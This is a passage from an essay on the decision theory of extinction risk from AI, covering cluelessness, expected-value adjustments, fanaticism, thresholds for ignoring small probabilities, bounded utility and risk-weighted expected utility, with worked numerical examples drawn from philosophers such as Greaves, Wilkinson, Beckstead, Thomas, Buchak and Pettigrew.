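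Nobody has any reason to think that helping the old lady is more likely than walking past to lead to the birth of the next tyrant. The two possibilities deserve equal credence, so they cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the foreseeable benefit. The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than another. The principle can contradict itself. For a book of unknown colour, it gives a 50% chance of red if the options are red and not red, but a much lower chance if each colour is a separate option. Greaves thinks the principle is safe enough in cases as symmetrical as the old lady's.

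That would free Balfour's Pascal from worrying about most of his actions, since he usually has no reason to think one more dangerous than another. But he did have a reason, however silly, for worrying about each shop, and Greaves thinks real decisions are often like this, a problem she calls complex cluelessness. Giving malaria nets saves children, but it also affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't appeal to indifference to cancel them out. Safety research that might also speed up a race raises the same problem.

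Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, concludes that if indirect effects matter most and the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, the permissive rule of maximality allows almost anything, because hardly any option beats another across the whole range. Even a charity that saves children from malaria might not rank above one that grants wishes to sick children. In the worked example, suppose a contribution is sure to move the risk up or down by the full share, but any credence between 40% and 70% that it lowers the risk is defensible. The expected effect then ranges from 498 lives lost to 996 saved, and maximality permits either joining the programme or staying away. It doesn't favour clinics over AI safety either, because the clinics also have uncertain long-term effects.

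The simplest reply is to make a best estimate of all the effects and choose the option with the highest expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends a view of this kind. On this view, a person can have a single best estimate and still expect it to change a lot after more thought, and that fragility would explain the feeling of being clueless. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a discussion note in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

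If Lewis is right, fragile estimates are mainly a reason to investigate. Suppose the contributor is 55% confident that the work helps, for an expected gain of 249 lives, and that a short study would move that figure to either 80% or 30%, with equal probability. A contributor who did the study first, and joined only if it raised their confidence to 80%, would save 747 lives in expectation. The study is useful only if it can find relevant evidence, which is less likely for effects centuries away than for the next few years of competition between AI companies.

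### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to estimates like the 2,490 lives for a different reason. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that a rough estimate should count for less than a careful one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky criticized, among other things, the claim that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

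He explains the idea with restaurant reviews. A new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The website BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each set at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. With that formula, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

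The average plays the part of a prior, which is what a person believes before seeing the particular estimate. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for charities. Suppose the value of possible actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. The adjusted estimate is

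X / (1 + s²)

For the mugger, Karnofsky supposes that the error is as large as the claim, so s equals X. Larger promises then give less reason to pay, because a claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

This depends on the error growing with the claim. If s stayed at 10, a claim of 1,000 would still be worth about 10 after the adjustment. It also depends on the bell curve, which treats very effective actions as practically impossible. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* warns against priors so strict that someone would have to keep disbelieving in the mugger's powers even after watching him perform miracles.

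Karnofsky's point still holds under a more forgiving prior. Suppose a contributor to the AI programme thinks that such careers typically save about 25 lives (another invented number), and measures errors as multiples, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the prior and the estimate of 2,490 are equally uncertain, the adjusted figure is their geometric mean, about 250 lives. If the estimate's error is twice as wide as the prior's, the figure is about 63. The contributor may still have an excellent career, but matching it would take less than $10 million in donations.

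The prior is hard to choose. Karnofsky admits that nobody knows whether to compare a charity with others of its type, with all charities or with everything people do to help others, and the choice can change the result tenfold. He later added that his argument counts against charities working on existential risk only if they rely on the size of the stakes and have no strong case that they can affect the outcome.

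## Fanaticism: must tiny chances of vast stakes decide?

Karnofsky's adjustment helps people who distrust an estimate. But some people would turn down a tiny chance of an enormous good even if they knew every figure was right. Expected-value reasoning can't justify their refusal once the good is large enough. Mathematicians noticed this problem in the early eighteenth century.

### The St. Petersburg game

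In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, described a game in which someone throws a die until a six appears. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In the modern version someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it first comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles with each toss while the chance of winning it halves, so the expected value is

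½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so someone who goes by expected winnings should pay any price to play. Daniel Bernoulli, who published his analysis in St. Petersburg in 1738, thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. He explained this with a logarithmic scale of utility, on which even a millionaire should pay no more than about $21. But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prizes double in utility instead of dollars, the expected utility is infinite, and such prizes are possible whenever utility has no upper limit.

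The four-premise argument about extinction avoids this problem because its stake is finite. If the game's prizes were lives, capped at the 8.3 billion people now alive, playing it would save about 34 lives in expectation. Raising the cap to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people would increase that to only 54.

### An exact definition

*In defense of fanaticism* (2020), by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

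If value has no upper limit, expected-value reasoning favors a tiny chance of a large enough payoff over any certain good. A gamble with probability ε of producing value V, and nothing otherwise, is worth ε × V, which is more than a certain value v whenever V is greater than v/ε. To outweigh saving a billion lives for certain, a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success would have to save more than 10¹⁰⁹ lives if it succeeded.

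Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000, which could buy enough malaria nets to save one life. The donor could instead fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought might support life in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but success would make infinitely many happy lives possible. The research therefore has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above zero, however small.

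The extinction argument concerns losses, for which there is a matching claim. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls it negative fanaticism: any certain loss is better than a tiny chance of some large enough loss. (He is not the Stuart Russell who compares AI development to Russian roulette.)

### Fifty thousand trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

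| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 3,505 | 10³⁵⁰⁵ | 3% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 sextillion |

Each trade seems worth taking, because refusing ten times as much life to avoid a tenth of a percent more risk would seem absurdly cautious. After 50,000 trades, though, you have given up a certain year of life for a ticket that almost never works, and you die that night.

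The same problem arises with other numbers, given two assumptions. The first is that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. Starting from any certain good, we can then construct a series of lottery tickets, each better than the one before, until the chance of winning is as small as we like. The second is that betterness is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together, these assumptions imply that the last ticket, with its tiny chance of a vast prize, is better than the certain good.

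Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Avoiding it requires rejecting one of the two assumptions. On a timid theory, a larger prize cannot always make up for a slight cut in probability. On an intransitive theory, every trade can be an improvement even if the last ticket is not better than the first.

### What each way out costs

Someone with intransitive preferences may accept all 50,000 trades and still prefer the original ticket to the last one. That person would then pay the devil to get the first ticket back, and the devil could start again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour allowing intransitive preferences, but they think it reasonable to become more confident in that option after seeing the difficulties with the others.

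The St. Petersburg game creates a problem for a reckless person. If the prizes grow fast enough, such a person prefers the game to any prize it could pay. Suppose they hold tickets for two separate games. Whatever prize the first game paid, they would gladly swap it for the unplayed ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before either game began.

Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who have to divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they were completely certain it would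 fail. For a reckless person today, the main reason to prevent extinction from AI might be that the survivors could one day discover an infinite good, and the deaths of 8.3 billion people would be a minor consideration.

Timidity also has strange implications. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change it to offer a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. They then repeatedly multiply the larger number by ten and subtract one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes in total, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Each change seems a clear improvement, because it saves ten times as many lives in the more likely winning case and only one fewer in the other. But a timid theory may imply that the final raffle is no better than the original.

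These drawbacks are hard to compare. Recklessness looks worst in cases with infinite or unlimited goods, whereas timidity can lead to odd choices about ordinary coin tosses. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. If ten billion years is almost as good as a life can get, a timid person should refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in return for one more second of misery on tails.

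### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. He gives little weight to the feeling that it is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

He doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value. Besides transitivity, his main argument uses two principles that sound much more modest:

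- Stochastic dominance: one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level.
- Background independence: adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options doesn't change which is better.

The second principle comes from an old objection to the view that people should maximise average wellbeing. It seems absurd that whether a couple should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, but on this view it can, because the Egyptians' lives affect the average.

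Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism face a similar objection. Suppose an opponent says that a one-in-a-million chance of saving many lives is no better than saving one life for certain, however many lives it might save. The objection arises when the opponent also counts the value of everything else in the universe, including the distant past, which neither option affects and about which the opponent is very uncertain.

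For any given target for the total value of the universe, the certain life makes the difference only if everything else falls short by less than one life. The gamble makes the difference if it succeeds and its prize is large enough to cover the shortfall. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, the chance of a shortfall of less than one life is under a millionth of the chance of any shortfall, so the gamble is more likely to reach the target. When this holds for every target, the gamble stochastically dominates the certain life. A bell curve can't produce this result because it falls away too fast at the extremes. A Cauchy distribution, which looks similar but has much fatter tails, can produce it if its spread is at least v/ε, which is a million lives here.

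The opponent must therefore say that the gamble is better after all, because of uncertainty about events that neither option can change. Wilkinson then supposes that all this uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, which scholars know less about than ancient Egypt. Years of digging could settle how much value its civilisation contained. Whatever the diggers found, the amount would then be known, and by background independence the opponent would again say that the gamble was no better than the certain life. The opponent knows this before the digging starts, but must still prefer the gamble until it ends.

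### The same objection to fanatics

Russell shows that this kind of inconsistency also affects fanatics. They must accept that some St. Petersburg games are better than any of the prizes those games can pay. If the second of two such games has slightly larger prizes, it is better than the first. But once someone plays the second game, it pays a finite prize, and the unplayed first game is better than any such prize. The fanatic therefore knows in advance that, however the second game turns out, it will look no better than the first.

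The Indus Valley argument assumes that one option is no better than another if it would be no better whatever you learned. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so the argument's premises contradict one another.

He finds a related problem with an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, who object that timid theories make our choices depend on how many people live in distant galaxies. Suppose a St. Petersburg game creates w lives, where w is 2, 4, 8 or more. One extra coin toss determines the results of two other lotteries, X and Y.

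| Lives created | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X gives a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. The original game gives two, four and eight lives at the same odds, so it is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. If distant lives never affected which local option was better, running the original game both here and in a distant galaxy would be better than running X here and Y there, even though both plans always create exactly 2w lives.

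Given stochastic dominance, nobody can consistently hold in general both that distant lives are irrelevant and that only the number of happy lives matters. Russell notes that a weaker principle, limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, is consistent and still supports fanaticism, but he doubts that people have much reason to believe it once the general principle has failed. He leaves open whether fanaticism is true.

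Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that a version of the argument survives Russell's objections. Christian Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a fully general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that people should respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. He adds that arguing for even a weak form of fanaticism requires more contentious premises.

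The dispute barely affects the three percent argument, because someone who rejects fanaticism can still prefer a 3% chance of saving everyone to the certainty of saving a thousand people. But a critic who wants to reject arguments based on Bostrom's much smaller probabilities needs a rule for where expected value stops applying.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a man of 56 doesn't worry about dying before tomorrow, although the mortality tables of the time put the probability at 1 in 10,189. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 with a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The St. Petersburg game is worth $13 under Buffon's threshold and $50 under Monton's.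 Buffon would refuse the devil's 9,206th trade, and Monton would refuse the 35,215th.

The table applies both thresholds to probabilities from the extinction debate. The smallest probability comes from Russell, who calculates from Bostrom's early estimates that cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives.

| Probability | Buffon's threshold | Monton's threshold |
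|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, 3% | Counts | Counts |
| Gowers's reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts |
| The contributor's share in the last section, 1 in 3.3 million | Ignored | Counts |
| Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, 1 in 100 million | Ignored | Counts |
| A reduction of 1 in 10²⁴ | Ignored | Ignored |

Three percent is 300 times Buffon's threshold, so neither rule lets a government ignore the risk. Whether one person may ignore their own share depends on whose threshold they use.

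Monton defends ignoring small probabilities partly by arguing that people live only once, so they can't repeat a long shot often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson replies that in moral decisions many people take many gambles, and some of them will succeed. This reply works for charities that back thousands of unrelated projects, but much less well for AI safety, because the contributors are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe.

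As with Lewis's example of crossing the road, a threshold gives different answers depending on how people divide up a risk. The 2022 tournament's 3% risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is roughly one in a million per day, or about 1 in 2,600 per year. Someone using Buffon's threshold would therefore ignore all of the risk if they applied it day by day, but count all of it if they applied it year by year. Monton's lower threshold has the same problem, since anyone who divided the period into slices of 40 microseconds could again ignore the whole risk.

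Outcomes cause the same difficulty. Survival has a 97% probability, but humanity could survive in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. Someone who ignored all these outcomes would have nothing left to compare.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and compares options by the middle of the ranking, using a small slice of probability at each end only to break ties. Dividing a 3% risk of extinction into smaller pieces makes no difference under this rule, because the pieces are all at the bad end and together are much larger than the slice there.

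This changes the result for an individual. The contributor's work lowers the risk from 3% to 2.99997%. Since most of that 3% already counts, the reduction counts in full, even with Buffon's threshold. The contributor's chance is negligible only if the threshold applies to the chance of making a difference, and anyone who dismisses that chance has to explain why the threshold should apply there.

Tail discounting still has a sharp threshold, so it can imply that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small probabilities because people can't calculate with unlimited precision. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold itself, so anyone who may ignore a probability of ε may also ignore 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability.

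The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that rules for ignoring tiny probabilities also leave those who follow them open to exploitation. Suppose a government ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. It has a research programme with a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of saving a million lives, but can run it only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the programme's overall chance of success is 0.75 in 10,000, which the government treats as zero. It therefore pays a small fee to exchange the programme for clinics that would save 100 lives if the coin landed heads. When the coin lands heads, the programme's chance of success rises above the threshold. The programme would now save 150 lives in expectation, more than the clinics' 100, so the government pays another fee to get it back.

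A government that expected the second offer could refuse the first. But it would then keep a programme whose chance of success it counts as zero, which defeats the purpose of the threshold. Kosonen has also argued that longtermism holds even if people ignore tiny probabilities.

### Putting a ceiling on value

A ceiling on utility avoids fanaticism without ignoring any probability. Suppose the value of n good lives, as a share of the most value there could ever be, is

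1 − 2^(−n / 10 billion)

Ten billion lives are then worth half of the maximum, 20 billion are worth three-quarters, and 30 billion are worth seven-eighths. A 1 in 10²⁴ chance is worth at most 1/10²⁴ of the maximum, however many lives are at stake.

The drawback is that each new life adds less than the one before. If the scale covers everyone who ever lives, and 100 billion people had good lives before us, everyone alive today adds only about a thousandth of what they would have added as the first people. Extinction would then be less of a loss because earlier civilisations did well, which is the Egyptology objection again. Russell describes a way round this, by capping value near us and value far away separately and adding the two. But once a distant galaxy is close to its cap, no improvement there could make up for a large loss here.

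Wilkinson objects that multiplying all the prizes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. On the scale above, a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain, but saving 40 billion for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 80 billion. Someone who wants to be more careful when more is at stake may welcome this result.

Other results are harder to defend. Kosonen shows that if the values of lives are added together, a ceiling on the total can lead a planner to prefer choices that are better for nobody and worse for some people. For example, each of ten billion people might be better off with an even chance of 45 extra years than with 20 extra years for certain. The planner would still give them the 20 years if extra value counts for less quickly enough as the total grows.

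Even with a ceiling on value, long shots can still decide a choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too. One policy would modestly benefit everyone if the historians are right. Another would help only a few people, and only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a miserable past is true. If the historians are right, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefits to everyone add very little value, so the policy based on the conspiracy theory can have the higher expected value.

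Extinction is a loss, so avoiding negative fanaticism requires a floor on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor less plausible than a ceiling, because another year of misery seems no less bad when there have already been many. A floor can also encourage recklessness with lives. If a billion deaths were nearly as bad as anything could be, a 3% chance that all 8.3 billion people die would be better than a 3.1% chance that one billion do.

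People who accept a ceiling on utility may still doubt that it is right. Many philosophers think people should treat doubts about moral theories like other uncertainty, by averaging utilities across the theories they find credible. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the average of a limited scale and an unlimited one is unlimited, so someone who is 99% confident in a ceiling would still be reckless because of the other 1%. They take this as a possible objection to averaging. One alternative is to follow the theory you find most credible.

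The effect on the extinction argument depends on how high the ceiling is. Suppose the ceiling equals the value of a trillion lives, and lives count almost fully until the total nears it. The expected loss from a 3% risk is still about 249 million living people, and the contributor saves about 2,490. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at most 10,000 lives instead of 100 million. A reduction of 1 in 10²⁴ would be worth no more than a trillionth of a life.

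### Relying on dominance alone

Tarsney has defended a theory with neither a threshold nor a ceiling. As Russell explains it, the theory's only requirement on choices between risky options is stochastic dominance. If neither option dominates the other, neither is better, and a person may choose either.

On its own, this requirement would permit nearly any choice. Suppose the contributor could instead save 100 lives for certain. The career in AI safety offers a better chance of saving more than 100 people, but the certain option offers a better chance of saving at least one, so neither dominates the other.

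Uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes the theory much more demanding. If that uncertainty has the fat tails of a Cauchy distribution and a spread much wider than 8.3 billion lives, the career dominates, because its expected 2,490 lives are more than 100. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks reasonable people have this sort of uncertainty, because they don't know how many other planets have life. He concludes that dominance can require people to take many gambles whose chance of success is as low as one in a billion, and probably much lower. The contributor's chance of 1 in 3.3 million is far above one in a billion.

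At a probability of 1 in 10²⁴, dominance may no longer settle the choice. For such a gamble to dominate saving 100,000 lives, uncertainty about the rest of the universe would have to span roughly 10²⁹ lives. With less uncertainty, a person could choose either option. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism, because taking such a gamble never counts as worse under the theory.

The theory also makes the duty to prevent extinction depend on what exists elsewhere in the universe. If scientists established that the rest of the universe was empty, dominance might no longer require the contributor to choose AI safety over saving 100 lives, even though the chance of preventing extinction and the number of people at risk would be the same.

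## Risk aversion when everything is at stake

Fanaticism is a problem with tiny probabilities, but maximizing expected value can also lead to alarming choices when the probabilities are close to a half, if you could lose everything on a single bet.

### Double or nothing

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described an imaginary game to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The game has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play it repeatedly.

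If two Earths are worth twice as much as one, each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But humanity survives only if it wins all ten, and the probability of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. The expected value is high only because that unlikely outcome contains 1,024 Earths. Someone who never stops playing is certain to lose everything eventually.

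Gamblers who bet repeatedly can avoid ruin by staking only a fraction of their money each round. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out which fraction makes their money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, it is 2p − 1, so a gambler with a 51% chance of winning stakes only 2%. The gambler never goes broke, but growth is slow. Ten rounds raise expected wealth by just 0.4%, and a typical gambler needs about 1,000 rounds to gain 22%. Over enough rounds, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction.

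The blogger Scott Alexander applied Kelly betting to technology in 2023. He thinks that inventing things is an excellent bet and that people have often been too cautious, for example about nuclear power. Most inventions that go wrong do limited damage, so humanity can absorb the loss and try again. But a Kelly bettor never stakes everything, however good the odds, and Alexander thinks that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

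AI development also happens in steps, and a Kelly bettor can take many small bets in a row. This answers Alexander only if a failed step would destroy a small part of what humanity has. If the first serious failure could kill everyone, dividing the work into steps doesn't reduce the stake.

The Kelly rule is compatible with expected utility theory. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, the scale Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Someone who values every dollar equally should still stake everything in every round. The central question is therefore whether a second Earth is worth as much as the first, and the mathematics of gambling can't answer it.

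Logarithmic utility also gives strange results for extinction. Suppose a planner's utility is the logarithm of the number of people alive. The planner would accept a 97% chance of doubling the population combined with a 3% chance that only two people survive. But no possible gain could justify even a one-in-a-trillion chance that nobody survives, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the number approaches zero. This violates the continuity condition, so here the planner's preferences do depart from expected utility theory.

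### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Some philosophers think a reasonable person can be risk-averse even about utility itself. Their evidence includes a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. You choose one gamble from each of two pairs, and each gamble's payout depends on which of 100 numbered tickets someone draws.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
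|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility, because A differs from B in exactly the same way that C differs from D. Together, the choices violate the independence condition.

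The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows them. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains it with a trip to the beach, which is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%, so the expected utility is 4. Another way to reach the same figure is to start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much:

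2 + 0.8 × (3 − 2) + 0.4 × (6 − 3) = 4

Risk-weighted expected utility replaces each of these probabilities with a weight given by a risk function, r, where r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r squares the probabilities, 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the trip is worth 3.12. A cautious person gives improvements less weight than their probabilities, and so gives bad outcomes more weight. Squaring also produces Allais's pattern if, for example, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.5.

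Now let survival be worth 100 and extinction 0. With a 3% risk, expected utility is 97. Squaring gives

0 + 0.97² × 100 = 94.09

A 3% risk of extinction therefore weighs as much as a 5.9% risk would under expected utility. If every life counts equally, it is as bad as the certain loss of 490 million lives, compared with 249 million under expected utility. Squaring the probability of survival nearly doubles the weight of any small risk of extinction.

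A person could be more cautious still, but Buchak thinks reasonable caution has a limit. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports her suggestion that someone may reasonably care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not much more. If the weights are powers of the probabilities, the limit is an exponent of about 2.6, which gives a 3% risk a weight of 7.6%. Even a very cautious person would therefore give the risk two or three times the weight of its probability, not hundreds of times.

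Risk weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism either. Squaring probabilities turns a one-in-a-million chance into a weight of one in a trillion, but a prize a million times larger makes up for it. Someone who weights risks this way would refuse Cowen's game at 51% but play at 97%, since doubling is worth the risk to them only if the chance of winning is above 71%.

### Pettigrew's reversal

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that survival could be worse than extinction, the only bad outcome considered so far. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) argues that if a long future might be full of misery, risk-averse people who share the longtermists' values should want humanity to end sooner. A revised version from later that year, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses the figures in this table, where one unit of value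 is a year of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy, with ten billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can choose between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation painlessly raises it by the same amount. In both cases, the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has far higher expected value. A donation to it adds about a billion years of happy life in expectation, whereas saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000.

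Pettigrew then raises probabilities to the power 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring. Someone with that attitude would rather see 35 birds for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The long happy future now gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million, and the long miserable one about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher.

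The argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one the correct theory of decision recommends, once it combines certain attitudes of yours with the values that morality sets.
2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. You should apply it with your own credences and your own attitude to risk, if these are rational and reasonable, and with utilities that measure the moral good.
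4. For a moderately risk-averse person today, giving to the Quiet End Foundation has the highest risk-weighted expected utility.

A second argument extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. Five would accept the risk to reach the summit, three would rather go down, and the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so even a bold donor should choose cautiously on humanity's behalf.

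Pettigrew doesn't ask anyone to act on this conclusion. He leaves open whether readers should accept it or take it as a sign that the longtermists' values, or their way of reasoning about morality, are wrong.

### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction, so raising it from 1% to 3% makes no difference. The probabilities of the two long futures matter much more. In this model, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first roughly when the probability of the happy future, raised to the chosen power, is smaller than the probability of the miserable one. The table keeps Pettigrew's ratio of 100 to 1 between these two probabilities.

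| Long happy future | Long miserable future | Power needed to favour extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 7.7 |

The last two rows exceed Buchak's limit of about 2.6. A longtermist who gives a good long future a 10% chance can therefore be as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable and still want to prevent extinction. Pettigrew's conclusion is a problem mainly for people who think such a future is extremely unlikely but work towards it because it would be so large.

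Different values can also change the result. If art and science add value beyond the pleasure people take in them, the happy future becomes better without the miserable one becoming equally worse. At a power of 1.5, the calculation favours the Happy Future Fund if the happy future becomes more than about two and a half times as good, but at 1.6 it doesn't favour the fund even if that future becomes eight times as good.

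A more practical objection to the fourth premise is that someone who fears a miserable future can try to prevent the misery. Reducing the probability of a miserable future by a given amount is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely, whatever a person's attitude to risk. The Quiet End Foundation is also fictional, and real attempts to end humanity would probably involve war, disease or dangerous technology. If they failed, they could leave the survivors in the miserable future that Pettigrew's donor most wants to avoid.

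Others reject the second premise because risk weighting can lead to a choice that is certain to turn out worse. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, who is planning two birdwatching trips. For each trip, one reserve offers 49 new species for certain, and another offers 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. The risky reserve on the second trip offers 100 exactly when the one on the first trip offers none. If Sheila makes each choice separately, she picks the safe reserve twice and sees 98 species, although the two risky reserves together would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan for the 100, and if she doesn't, her mistake is no worse than that of someone who bets one way, learns something new and then bets the other way.

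### Whose caution counts?

Mogensen objects to choosing cautiously on behalf of future people. He imagines two people with Allais's preferences. Under one plan, Afryea gets gamble B and Beom-seok gets gamble C, while under the other, Afryea gets A and Beom-seok gets D. Both prefer the first plan. But whichever ticket comes up, the two plans pay the same two prizes and differ only in who gets which, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and then applies a shared attitude to risk, as Pettigrew proposes, will rank the plans equally.

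Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means first working out how good a gamble is for each person, then adding up the results. This is impossible for people who might never exist, because they have no level of welfare in futures without them. Respect for other people's caution may therefore give us very little guidance about the far future. Pettigrew replied to an earlier draft that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected. Mogensen finds this hard to accept when a plan goes against what both people affected want.

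Buchak reached a very different conclusion from Pettigrew's. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that preventing extinction should come before improving people's health today, which should come before improving the chances of a wonderful distant future.

### Caution about making no difference

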